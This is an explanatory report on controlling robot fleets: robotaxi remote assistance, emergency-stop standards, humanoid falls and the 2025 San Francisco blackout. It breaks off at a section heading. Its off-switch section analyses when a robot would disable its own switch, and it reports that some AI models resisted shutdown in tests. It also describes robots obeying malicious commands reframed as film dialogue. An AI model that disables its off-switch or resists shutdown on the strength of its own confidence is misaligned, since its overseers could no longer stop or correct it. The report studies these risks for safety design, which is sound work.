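# Centralised control of robot fleets: off-switches, rules, audit rights and dependence on a single supplier

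## Robot fleets and the ways they are controlled from a distance

A robot fleet is a group of robots that run shared software and are controlled from one centre. The largest fleets now working among the public are robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Other fleets consist of delivery robots, humanoids or care robots. A fleet usually has a maker, which builds the robots or their software and keeps technical access to them after sale; an operator, which runs them day to day; and an owner, which has bought or leased them. One company can hold several of these roles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, writes the driving software and operates the service. A humanoid leased to a care company may have a different company in each role, and those companies' interests can differ.

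A thousand robots running shared software carry a different risk from a thousand separate machines. Suppose each of a thousand unconnected robots has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any given day. On average one breaks down per day, and the chance of all thousand failing together is negligible. Now suppose all thousand run the same program, which has a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a fault that stops every copy. The average is still one breakdown a day, but all thousand robots fail together roughly once every three years. Engineers call the failure of many units at once from a shared cause a common-mode failure. A repair crew that can easily handle one breakdown a day would be overwhelmed by a thousand at once.

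Smaller mistakes also spread across a fleet through shared software. Waymo cars failed to yield to school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 24 times in a year, according to a CBS News count cited in SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company had responded with software changes. Every car can receive those changes, whereas correcting a human driver reaches only that driver, so shared software also makes errors easier to fix.

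The sharing also concentrates control. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven autonomous-vehicle companies that month about staff who help the cars from abroad. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his warning that hostile actors who seized a centre where such staff work might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Whether they would gain that much control depends on what the staff can make a car do, which differs between companies.

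### How large the fleets are

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report summarised in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The company's own count in February was 3,000 (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates by city, collected in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver. The number of cars in a city matters most when stationary cars block streets, but the national total matters more for a software fault. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

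China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, though some press reports give the year as 2027. Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, gave the forecast at a press conference on 19 October 2026. In the Chinese wording reported in *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台* (李, 2026), Wei put output in the first half of this year above 40,000 and expected the full year to pass 100,000. Wei's deputy, Gan Xiaobin, had given the same forecast for 2026 on 7 July, according to *今年我国人形机器人整机产量有望突破10万台* (龚 and 周, 2026).

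That is a forecast of production, and many of those robots may never join a fleet in the sense used here. The ministry has a separate and much smaller target for robots at work. It aims to have the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to 经济参考报's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026). The gap between production and deployment also appears within single companies. Agibot, a Shanghai maker, reached a total of 15,000 robots in June, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), while one of its executives told 经济参考报 that deployment of its G2 factory model would grow to 100 units in the third quarter. Unitree, another large Chinese maker, had built about 11,000 two-legged humanoids by early June, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026).

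None of these totals separates robots in homes from robots in factories, shops and laboratories, and the size of the household fleet is unknown. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (高, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are testing and deploying such robots in more than 300 settings, including household service.

### From the control centre to the motor

When an operator orders a robot to stop its task and stand aside, the order passes through up to six layers, and different people can interfere at each.

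A command to a robot may start on the maker's servers, even when the operator gives it, because the maker often hosts the operator's control panel. The servers also hold the user accounts and software versions, and the maker keeps the signing key, a secret number that marks software as genuine so that robots will install it. Part of the robot's reasoning may also run on the servers. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes current humanoids as relying on large AI models and dividing work between the cloud, nearby computers and the robot itself. Where a robot depends on the servers for reasoning, the maker could cripple it by closing an account, without sending a stop command. The maker's staff can act through these servers, and so can anyone who steals their credentials.

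The operator's fleet software assigns tasks, shows where each robot is, and lets a dispatcher send instructions to one robot or all of them. A fleet-wide command is an instruction that stops, restricts or changes many robots at once. It may take the dispatcher no more effort than an order to a single robot.

The order then crosses a network, usually a mobile one, which takes time. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison by Senator Edward J. Markey's office of companies' answers to his letters, found averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and no federal standard for these delays. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. The network's owner, or someone who jams the signal, can block an order but cannot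 easily forge one if the operator has protected the link. Several companies told the senator's office that a car without timely contact goes into a minimal risk condition, the stable state a robot enters when it cannot safely continue, often by pulling to the side of the road. This does not always clear the road. A power cut in San Francisco left numerous Waymo cars standing in busy streets, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

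The onboard model turns the order into a plan of movement. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, splits this work between a slower and a faster model. The slower one handles images and language, runs seven to nine times a second, and passes its interpretation of the scene to the faster one. In the later version, the faster model sets joint targets 200 times a second, according to a summary in Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02*.

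Because the upper model takes instructions in ordinary language, anyone who can talk or type to the robot may be able to act at this layer. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, tested this with American colleagues. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that several AI-controlled robots refused plainly malicious commands, then obeyed similar ones presented as film dialogue. One commercial robot dog identified crowds as places for an explosive. The researchers had no account with the maker's control centre and did not touch any hardware. Barez also doubts that rules for robotaxis will suit home robots, because cars work on mapped roads under fixed traffic law and kitchens have no equivalent.

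The low-level controller sits below the model, keeping the machine balanced and driving its motors. According to the same Alex Knowledge Base summary, Figure's controller runs a thousand times a second. This layer used to be code that an engineer could read, but Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of it. People can still test how such a network behaves, but nobody can check it line by line, and in practice only the maker can alter it.

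How well this layer keeps outsiders out is disputed. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told the February hearing that the controls for go, stop and steer sit in an embedded layer "that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). In March Tesla wrote to Markey that its remote staff may take direct control of a robotaxi, at up to ten miles an hour, once every other intervention has failed. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes the letter. The two statements would be consistent if the embedded layer receives a remote driver's commands as requests and carries them out, so that a person in Austin or Palo Alto could move the car without direct access to that layer.

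The last control is a physical switch, the emergency stop, which halts one machine's hazardous motion independently of its ordinary software. Anyone who can reach it can use it. Barez wants AI-driven robots to have this kind of stop, as well as zones around people that the arms cannot enter, because both would work even when the model is wrong. Physical access to a robotaxi, however, doesn't always give a person control of it. When a police officer had to move a Waymo car during a shooting, he took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat and nearly another minute, in contact with the company, to disengage the automated driving and take the wheel. The whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to the company's account in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

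### Remote assistance

Most human communication between a control centre and a robotaxi is remote assistance, in which staff answer the robot's requests for help without continuously steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens this to "phone-a-friend". When the car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an agent, who looks at the camera feeds and suggests, for example, a lane or a path. The software then uses or discards the suggestion. Agents do not watch the cars for trouble. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based event response team could go further, by prompting a stopped car to creep forward at 3 km/h, and Waymo told Senator Markey that this had never happened outside training.

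Other companies give their remote staff more control. Tesla admits in its letter that its staff can drive the cars, and the newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese services Apollo Go and WeRide use true remote driving. People with the same job title can therefore be advisers at one company and drivers at another.

Remote advice alone can lead a car to commit a traffic offence. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car wrong information. One case cannot show how often the software catches bad advice. The companies could show this, but all seven refused to disclose even how often their staff step in. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated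 vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, not who is really driving. This seems right, and it makes the companies' refusal more serious, because outsiders cannot judge that combined safety without the missing numbers.

A problem that affects many cars at once could also overload the remote staff. In February Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works when cars need help at different times. If a shared cause made a third of them send questions at once, each agent would have about 14 cars to handle.

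### Four powers

Control of a fleet consists of four powers: to stop, change, restrict and inspect. Stopping can apply to one robot or all of them. Changing means altering how the robots behave, usually through an over-the-air update, which is new software sent through a network. Restricting means narrowing the operating domain, the places, times and conditions in which a robot may work, without changing the software. For example, an operator might lower a speed limit, switch off a function or draw a geofence, a boundary on a map that the robots must not cross. Inspecting means examining the fleet's software, records and operations, and the power to do so is an audit right when it is based on law or a contract.

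These forms of control overlap. Shrinking a geofence to nothing, for example, has the same effect as a stop command. The power to change a robot's software tends to include the others, because whoever can install new software can usually rewrite what the stop command does, where the boundary lies and what the logs record. The main exception is an emergency stop that does not depend on software, which is a good reason to have one.

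People far from a robot's maker can have one power over the robot without the others. On 2 December 2026, China's ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that work closely with people, such as in home care and childcare. The standard would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). The switch would let users restrict the robot, but not see what data it has sent away or refuse an update.

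### Ability, permission and authority

The technical ability, contractual permission and legal authority to use a power over a robot fleet can each belong to a different party. Technical ability depends on passwords, keys and hardware. Legal authority can override a contract.

In a hypothetical case, a care company leases a humanoid robot from its maker and places it in the flat of an eighty-year-old woman who needs it to get out of bed. The same model has just injured someone in another city, and someone must decide whether hers should keep working tonight. The maker is able to disable the robot from its servers within minutes, but the lease gives only the care company permission to suspend the service, because its clients depend on the robots. The care company's own software can only send the robot back to its charging dock, and the maker could wake it again. A product-safety regulator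 has the authority to order the whole model out of use, but it has no login and, without a register, may not know which flats the robots are in. The woman can press the emergency stop, which stops her robot until somebody releases the button, but this would leave her without help in the morning.

If the maker acts alone, it may prevent a second injury but break its contract. If the maker waits for the care company, the robot keeps lifting her. An order from the regulator would settle who decides, but only the maker could carry it out quickly.

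Parts of the Chinese proposals bear on this split. The ethics standard would set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers, and would give each humanoid a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. By May 2026 a register already held identity codes for more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies, and a draft rule of November would extend codes to every kind of robot, as reported in IT之家's *工信部就机器人"身份证"暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人"一机一码* (2026). A code would help the regulator find the flat, but it would not let anyone switch the robot off. The June notice on deployment encourages "humanoid robots as a service", with payment by use and operating leases, so more robots are likely to work in places whose occupants neither own them nor hold the contract.

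## Stopping a single robot safely

The woman with the leased care robot can always press its emergency stop, but whether that makes her safer depends on what the robot is doing and what the button does to its motors. Engineers distinguish between several events that people ordinarily call a "stop".

| Event | What starts it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | One deliberate human action, usually a push on a red button | Halts and loses power to its motors until somebody resets it |
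| Protective stop | A safety device, such as a gate switch or a sensor that detects a person | Halts but keeps its place in the task, so that work can resume |
| Minimal risk condition | The robot's own software, after a fault or lost contact | Moves to a state its designers judged stable, such as the roadside |
| Remote stop | A command sent over a network | Whatever its software does with the command: freeze, park or return to its dock |
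| Loss of power | A flat battery, a broken cable or a deliberate cut | Goes slack, or locks if it has brakes that close without current |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers emergency stops in ISO 13850. ISO (2006) defined an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts to avert or reduce a hazard. Under the current edition (ISO, 2015), releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

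ISO 13850 allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, and the machine comes to rest in what Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, calls an uncontrolled manner. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they brake the machine, then cuts power once it is still. Designers choose between them after assessing the risks. The standard does not accept a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on after the machine halts, because a powered machine can move again.

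### Why a humanoid falls

A factory arm can be stopped safely by cutting its power. Its base is bolted to the floor, and springs clamp brakes onto its joints when the current fails, so it stops within a measurable distance. The latest edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, and also covers position holding and power loss. It includes a method for measuring stopping time and distance, which helps a factory decide where to put its fences. The normal stop is for ordinary use. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, it should halt the arm without dropping the load and discourage workers from using the emergency stop to end everyday tasks.

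A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the robot is modelled as a rod standing on end, with its centre of mass a metre above the floor, an uncorrected lean of two degrees grows to about 30 degrees in roughly a second, and the robot hits the floor soon after. Digit 5, a humanoid from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped by 80 centimetres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, as much as a 50-kilogram sack falling two metres. Locking the joints with brakes would not solve the problem, because the robot may stay up if both feet happen to be square beneath it but will topple if the power fails in the middle of a step.

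Makers quoted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* say they know of no one seriously hurt by a humanoid. But few humanoids work close to people yet, so this is weak evidence of how safe people will be when many do.

Agility Robotics' experience with its Digit robot shows how hard it is to stop a robot safely. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. The next version had an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also had a category 1 stop and a handheld control for the customer's staff. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind physical barriers.

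Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes how the robot watches for people and then steers around them, stands still or sits down. Sitting is useful because a seated robot no longer has to balance and can lose power without falling. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, presents this as a move beyond a robot that shuts off and restarts, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Customers will not get early access until the first half of 2027, so evidence from ordinary workplaces is some way off.

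Other makers accept that the robot may fall, or build it without legs. Neura Robotics, a German company, told the same reporters that its 80-kilogram 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a demolished building. Dexmate, in California, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base.

### How strict the standard should be

ISO's members proposed a standard for balancing robots when no existing one fitted. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves about, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes machines that must balance, and ISO 13482 on service robots leaves out industrial sites. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and hope to publish around May 2028. In September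 2026 the text was still in committee review, with a vote by 89 member countries to follow.

ISO's committee draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled balancing machines. The draft applies only to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator. For homes, shops and exhibition halls, which it doesn't cover, the nearest international text is a new edition of ISO 13482, now in final draft, which includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people. China is also drafting humanoid standards, including the ethics standard that Stan describes.

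The drafting of ISO 25785-1 has divided roboticists over how strict it should be, according to The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*. David Brandt, technology chief at the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, publicly argues for strictness. He writes in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a power cut, a defect or a software fault can make a humanoid fall, and that a fall is physically dangerous to people if the robot weighs more than 30 kilograms. He thinks the safety functions may have to reach performance level e, the highest grade in the standard for safety controls, depending on the setting. Digit's onboard safety controller meets level d, one grade lower, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

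A difference of one grade changes the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten. Level d allows a safety function to fail dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours, and level e once every 10 million to 100 million. Ten thousand humanoids working 20 hours a day would run for 73 million hours a year, so level d would permit between 7 and 73 dangerous failures a year, and level e no more than about 7. A dangerous failure means that the protection would not work if somebody needed it, so only some of these failures would end in an injury.

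Brandt's company sells robot arms that compete with humanoids and would gain from a strict standard, but his physics is right. A heavy two-legged robot can hardly pass a rule that it must be harmless when its power fails beside a person, because every method of falling gently needs some working parts. Digit 5 might pass a rule that such failures must be rare and people must usually be out of reach. That second rule seems defensible in a warehouse with trained staff and marked floors, but it is much harder to defend in a kitchen, where nobody can keep a toddler two metres away.

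### Three awkward places to stop

If something goes wrong while the care robot is lifting its user out of bed, it needs to lower her before it loses power. If its arms go slack, it will drop her. If its brakes lock, she will be left hanging in the air, and releasing the stop button will not bring her down because the robot is not allowed to restart automatically.

An older edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996), required a stop to create no additional hazards and noted that some equipment, such as a magnetic clamp, might have to keep running. The case for this is much stronger when a machine is holding a patient rather than a piece of metal. BSI's *Safety of machinery emergency stop function principles for design* notes that the standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Ordinary patient hoists have an emergency lowering control, and a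 lifting robot should also have one that works without its main software.

If a robotaxi detects a sensor fault with its front wheels on a railway crossing, an emergency stop, a protective stop or a dead battery would leave it in the path of a train. At 20 km/h the car would clear a ten-metre crossing in under two seconds, so the sensible minimal risk condition is to stop on the far side, even with a faulty sensor. A remote command to halt immediately is dangerous here, since the dispatcher may not know where the car is. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that factory engineers should approve exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when its permission to work ends. For a car, the equivalent is an order to clear the tracks, junction or tunnel and then stop. This relies on the car to judge where it is, so it does not work if that judgement has failed.

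During a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot reportedly lost its remote-control link, fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to power it down (NDTV, *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*). Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes this to a technical malfunction rather than the robot acting independently. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off, according to a column by Mala Bhargava in Mint.

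Cutting a robot's power is usually risky because the robot may fall, but this one was already on the floor. An immediate category 0 stop was therefore the right response, but apparently nobody had a stop control within reach. The lost link should also have triggered a protective stop, so two protections seem to have been missing or broken. The draft ISO standard would not have applied because members of the public were present.

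At a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, a dancing robot flung its arms about and scattered the crockery. Boran's *The robot didn't go rogue* describes several employees wrestling with it while another used a phone, apparently looking for a way to stop it in an app. She advises that a stop must be obvious, immediate and practised. A control that can be reached only from one person's phone is a remote stop, even if the maker calls it something else.

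### The off-switch game

None of these robots resisted the stop on purpose. Robots that run on AI models raise a further problem, because a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to keep its off-switch from working. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

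"The Off-Switch Game" models a game between one human and one robot. The robot is built to maximise the human's benefit but is unsure what would benefit her. It moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

For example, a household robot might be about to throw away a pile of papers. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that the pile is rubbish, in which case throwing it away is worth +10 to the owner, and 0.4 that she needs the papers, in which case throwing it away is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, she allows the disposal when the papers are rubbish and stops it when they are not, so waiting is the best of the three options, worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 =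 6 on average.

In general, if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the robot learns something from whether she presses the switch. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain how the action will turn out, and disappears when it is completely certain.

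It also shrinks if she makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the papers are rubbish or not:

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

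If the owner errs too often, the robot in the first row should switch itself off, which is inconvenient but harmless. In the other rows, it should go ahead without her, for example by disabling the switch. The robot that is 99% sure has a reason to overrule anyone who errs more than one time in fifty, but its confidence may be misplaced.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake and the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

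Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value to her rises, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, π′ would be zero and only the loss would remain. The paper's example of a bad judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Most people would agree, so the right design sometimes withholds the switch from the person nearest the robot.

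The result also depends on whose interests the person at the switch serves. Suppose the owner's nephew holds the switch and wants the papers gone because they include a will that leaves him out. He allows the disposal when it harms her and stops it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8, and a robot built to serve her should not defer to him. Now suppose the robot is built to serve its maker, while the owner uses the switch to protect her own interests. If those have no connection with the maker's, the robot learns nothing from her decision about what serves the maker, and waiting never beats its own best choice. This is the most worrying part of the analysis for the leased care robot, where the occupant, the care company and the maker can all want different things.

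Making the robot doubt everything does not solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the difficulty: a robot that is too sure, and expects human error, has less reason to defer, while one that is too unsure always defers and is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that added doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, and a household humanoid has a great many. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn only from the human's choice. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide.

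All this describes an idealised agent that calculates expected values. Today's robot models learn from demonstrations and trial and error, and that training does not guarantee the well-calibrated uncertainty that the theorem requires. In tests, some AI models have also resisted shutdown.

### A stop that bypasses the model

These doubts are a good argument for a stop that works whatever the model computes. Bhargava, like Barez, wants a physical switch that needs no Wi-Fi, cloud service or cooperation from the robot. In the usual design, pressing the button opens an electrical circuit, and a relay then cuts power to the motors. The model may keep issuing commands, but the motors can't carry them out without current. Satyress, a Californian company, is developing a four-legged rescue robot with further safeguards. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'*, a 2026 article,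 describes brakes and pin locks that hold the robot still after a failure, and air tanks that a bystander can pierce to stop it.

For a humanoid, this independence is incomplete. Cutting the power at once makes the robot fall, and sitting down first needs the balance software, which in Figure's robots is itself a neural network. Engineers can limit this dependence on software with a timer that gives the robot, say, three seconds to sit before the relay cuts the power, even if it is still standing. The model cannot extend the time, though a fault in the balance software would still make the robot fall.

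Protective stops have a similar gap. Digit 5 detects people using AI that runs on an Nvidia chip. A separate controller triggers the response, but only if the AI detects the person. Agility wants makers to measure how often such detectors fail and to keep monitoring them in use. This is sensible, but at present only the makers can do it.

The button also has to be within reach. A person lying under a robot may not be able to press a switch on its back. A wireless button brings back the choice that troubled Agility, between a robot that falls when the signal drops and one that keeps going without it. If anyone can reach the button, a thief or a bored child can press it too. That risk seems acceptable for a home robot, provided that a stop leaves the robot seated and its user on the bed. The button stops only one robot, and other copies may have the same fault with no one beside them to stop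 them.

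## Stopping a whole fleet at once

When a maker learns that every copy of a robot has the same dangerous fault, it can stop them all with one command. But stopping many robots at once can cause problems that stopping one does not. If one robotaxi halts in a traffic lane, drivers go round it until a roadside crew arrives. If a hundred halt on the same evening, they can close a main road, and the crews get stuck in the jam. As 김현민 (2026) relates in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, the Chinese technology publication 36Kr concluded from an outage in Wuhan that dozens of safe stops together are a new danger to the city's traffic, even though a safe stop may be right for each car.

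The time needed to clear the cars also grows with their number. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average Waymo hold-up at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation into city records. If ten crews each took 20 minutes per car, they would need three hours and twenty minutes to clear a hundred stalled cars.

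### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At some of them, though, the car first sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction until the agent replied.

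The times below come from what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, and from the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
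| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation climb far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
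| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The peak came after the suspension because ending new rides did not take cars off the road, and they still had to drive past the same dark lights.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two per car. Several accounts misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

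That leaves about 60 that did not. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that police or firefighters had moved two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars, and SFMTA thinks even this is an undercount because filling in forms was nobody's priority that evening. Waymo treats the length and location of each stop as confidential, so the city cannot tell how many of the 1,593 stops were two-minute pauses and how many blocked a junction for an hour.

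SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one Muni transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted the company's chief executive about a blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

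The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, during an earlier city emergency, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

### The arithmetic of waiting

A fleet that copes well for hours can still end up with most of its cars stopped, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose 800 cars share 20 helpers, each answer takes a helper one minute, and each car drives for ten minutes between requests. The helpers can give 20 answers a minute. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send about 73 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It grows until only about 200 cars are still driving, which together send 20 requests a minute.

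At that point the number of cars equals the answers per minute multiplied by the length of a car's cycle, the time from one request to the next:

800 cars = 20 answers per minute × 40 minutes

The car drives for ten of those 40 minutes, spends one with a helper and waits for the other 29. At any moment about 200 cars are driving, 20 are with a helper and 580 are waiting.

| Change to the example | Cars driving | Cars stationary |
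|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 |
| 40 helpers instead of 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 400 cars instead of 800 | 200 | 200 |
| A request every 20 minutes of driving | 400 | 400 |
| A request every 60 minutes of driving | 787 | 13 |

Twenty helpers can keep about 200 cars moving, and almost every car beyond that number adds to the queue standing at junctions, so halving the fleet leaves just as many cars driving. Once the queue has formed, the operator loses almost no rides by withdrawing cars.

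The queue can also build with little warning. If each car needed help once every two hours, only about seven of the 20 helpers would be busy at a time, and a manager might think the team too large. But the helpers fall behind when cars need help more often than about once every 40 minutes. A blackout can quickly cause this because the traffic lights go out for every car at once.

The example doesn't fully match the real event. If Waymo had as many agents on duty in December as in February, about 70, they could have answered 4,200 requests an hour at a minute each. That would have been enough even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and half had fallen in the worst hour. So either answers took much longer than a minute, cars sent several requests each, fewer agents were free, or the system handed out the requests badly. Waymo has published the number of long stops, but not the number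 of requests or how long each one took. Those figures would show which explanation is right.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor queue management was to blame. He describes poor systems for sorting and assigning requests as a wider problem in the industry, one that can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone would. He also suggests that a mobile network failure may have cut the cars off, or that the cars may have rejected every suggestion the agents sent. Waymo later described a backlog of requests, which supports the queue explanation over the other two.

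Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the third car in a line does no good while the first is still stuck, so the order of answers matters as much as their number. In the Fast Company investigation, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. If the 580 waiting cars in the example stood in groups of six, there would be about 97 groups, and 20 helpers could answer the front car of each in five minutes. Helpers who took requests in order of arrival might spend those minutes on cars with nowhere to go. The cars behind would still need answers when they reached the junction, unless one answer could cover the whole line. Smith thinks a company whose system treats each car as independent may find such jams hard to clear. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same pattern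 in KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), saying that "the rest turn into paperweights" when the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do.

### What Waymo could have done sooner

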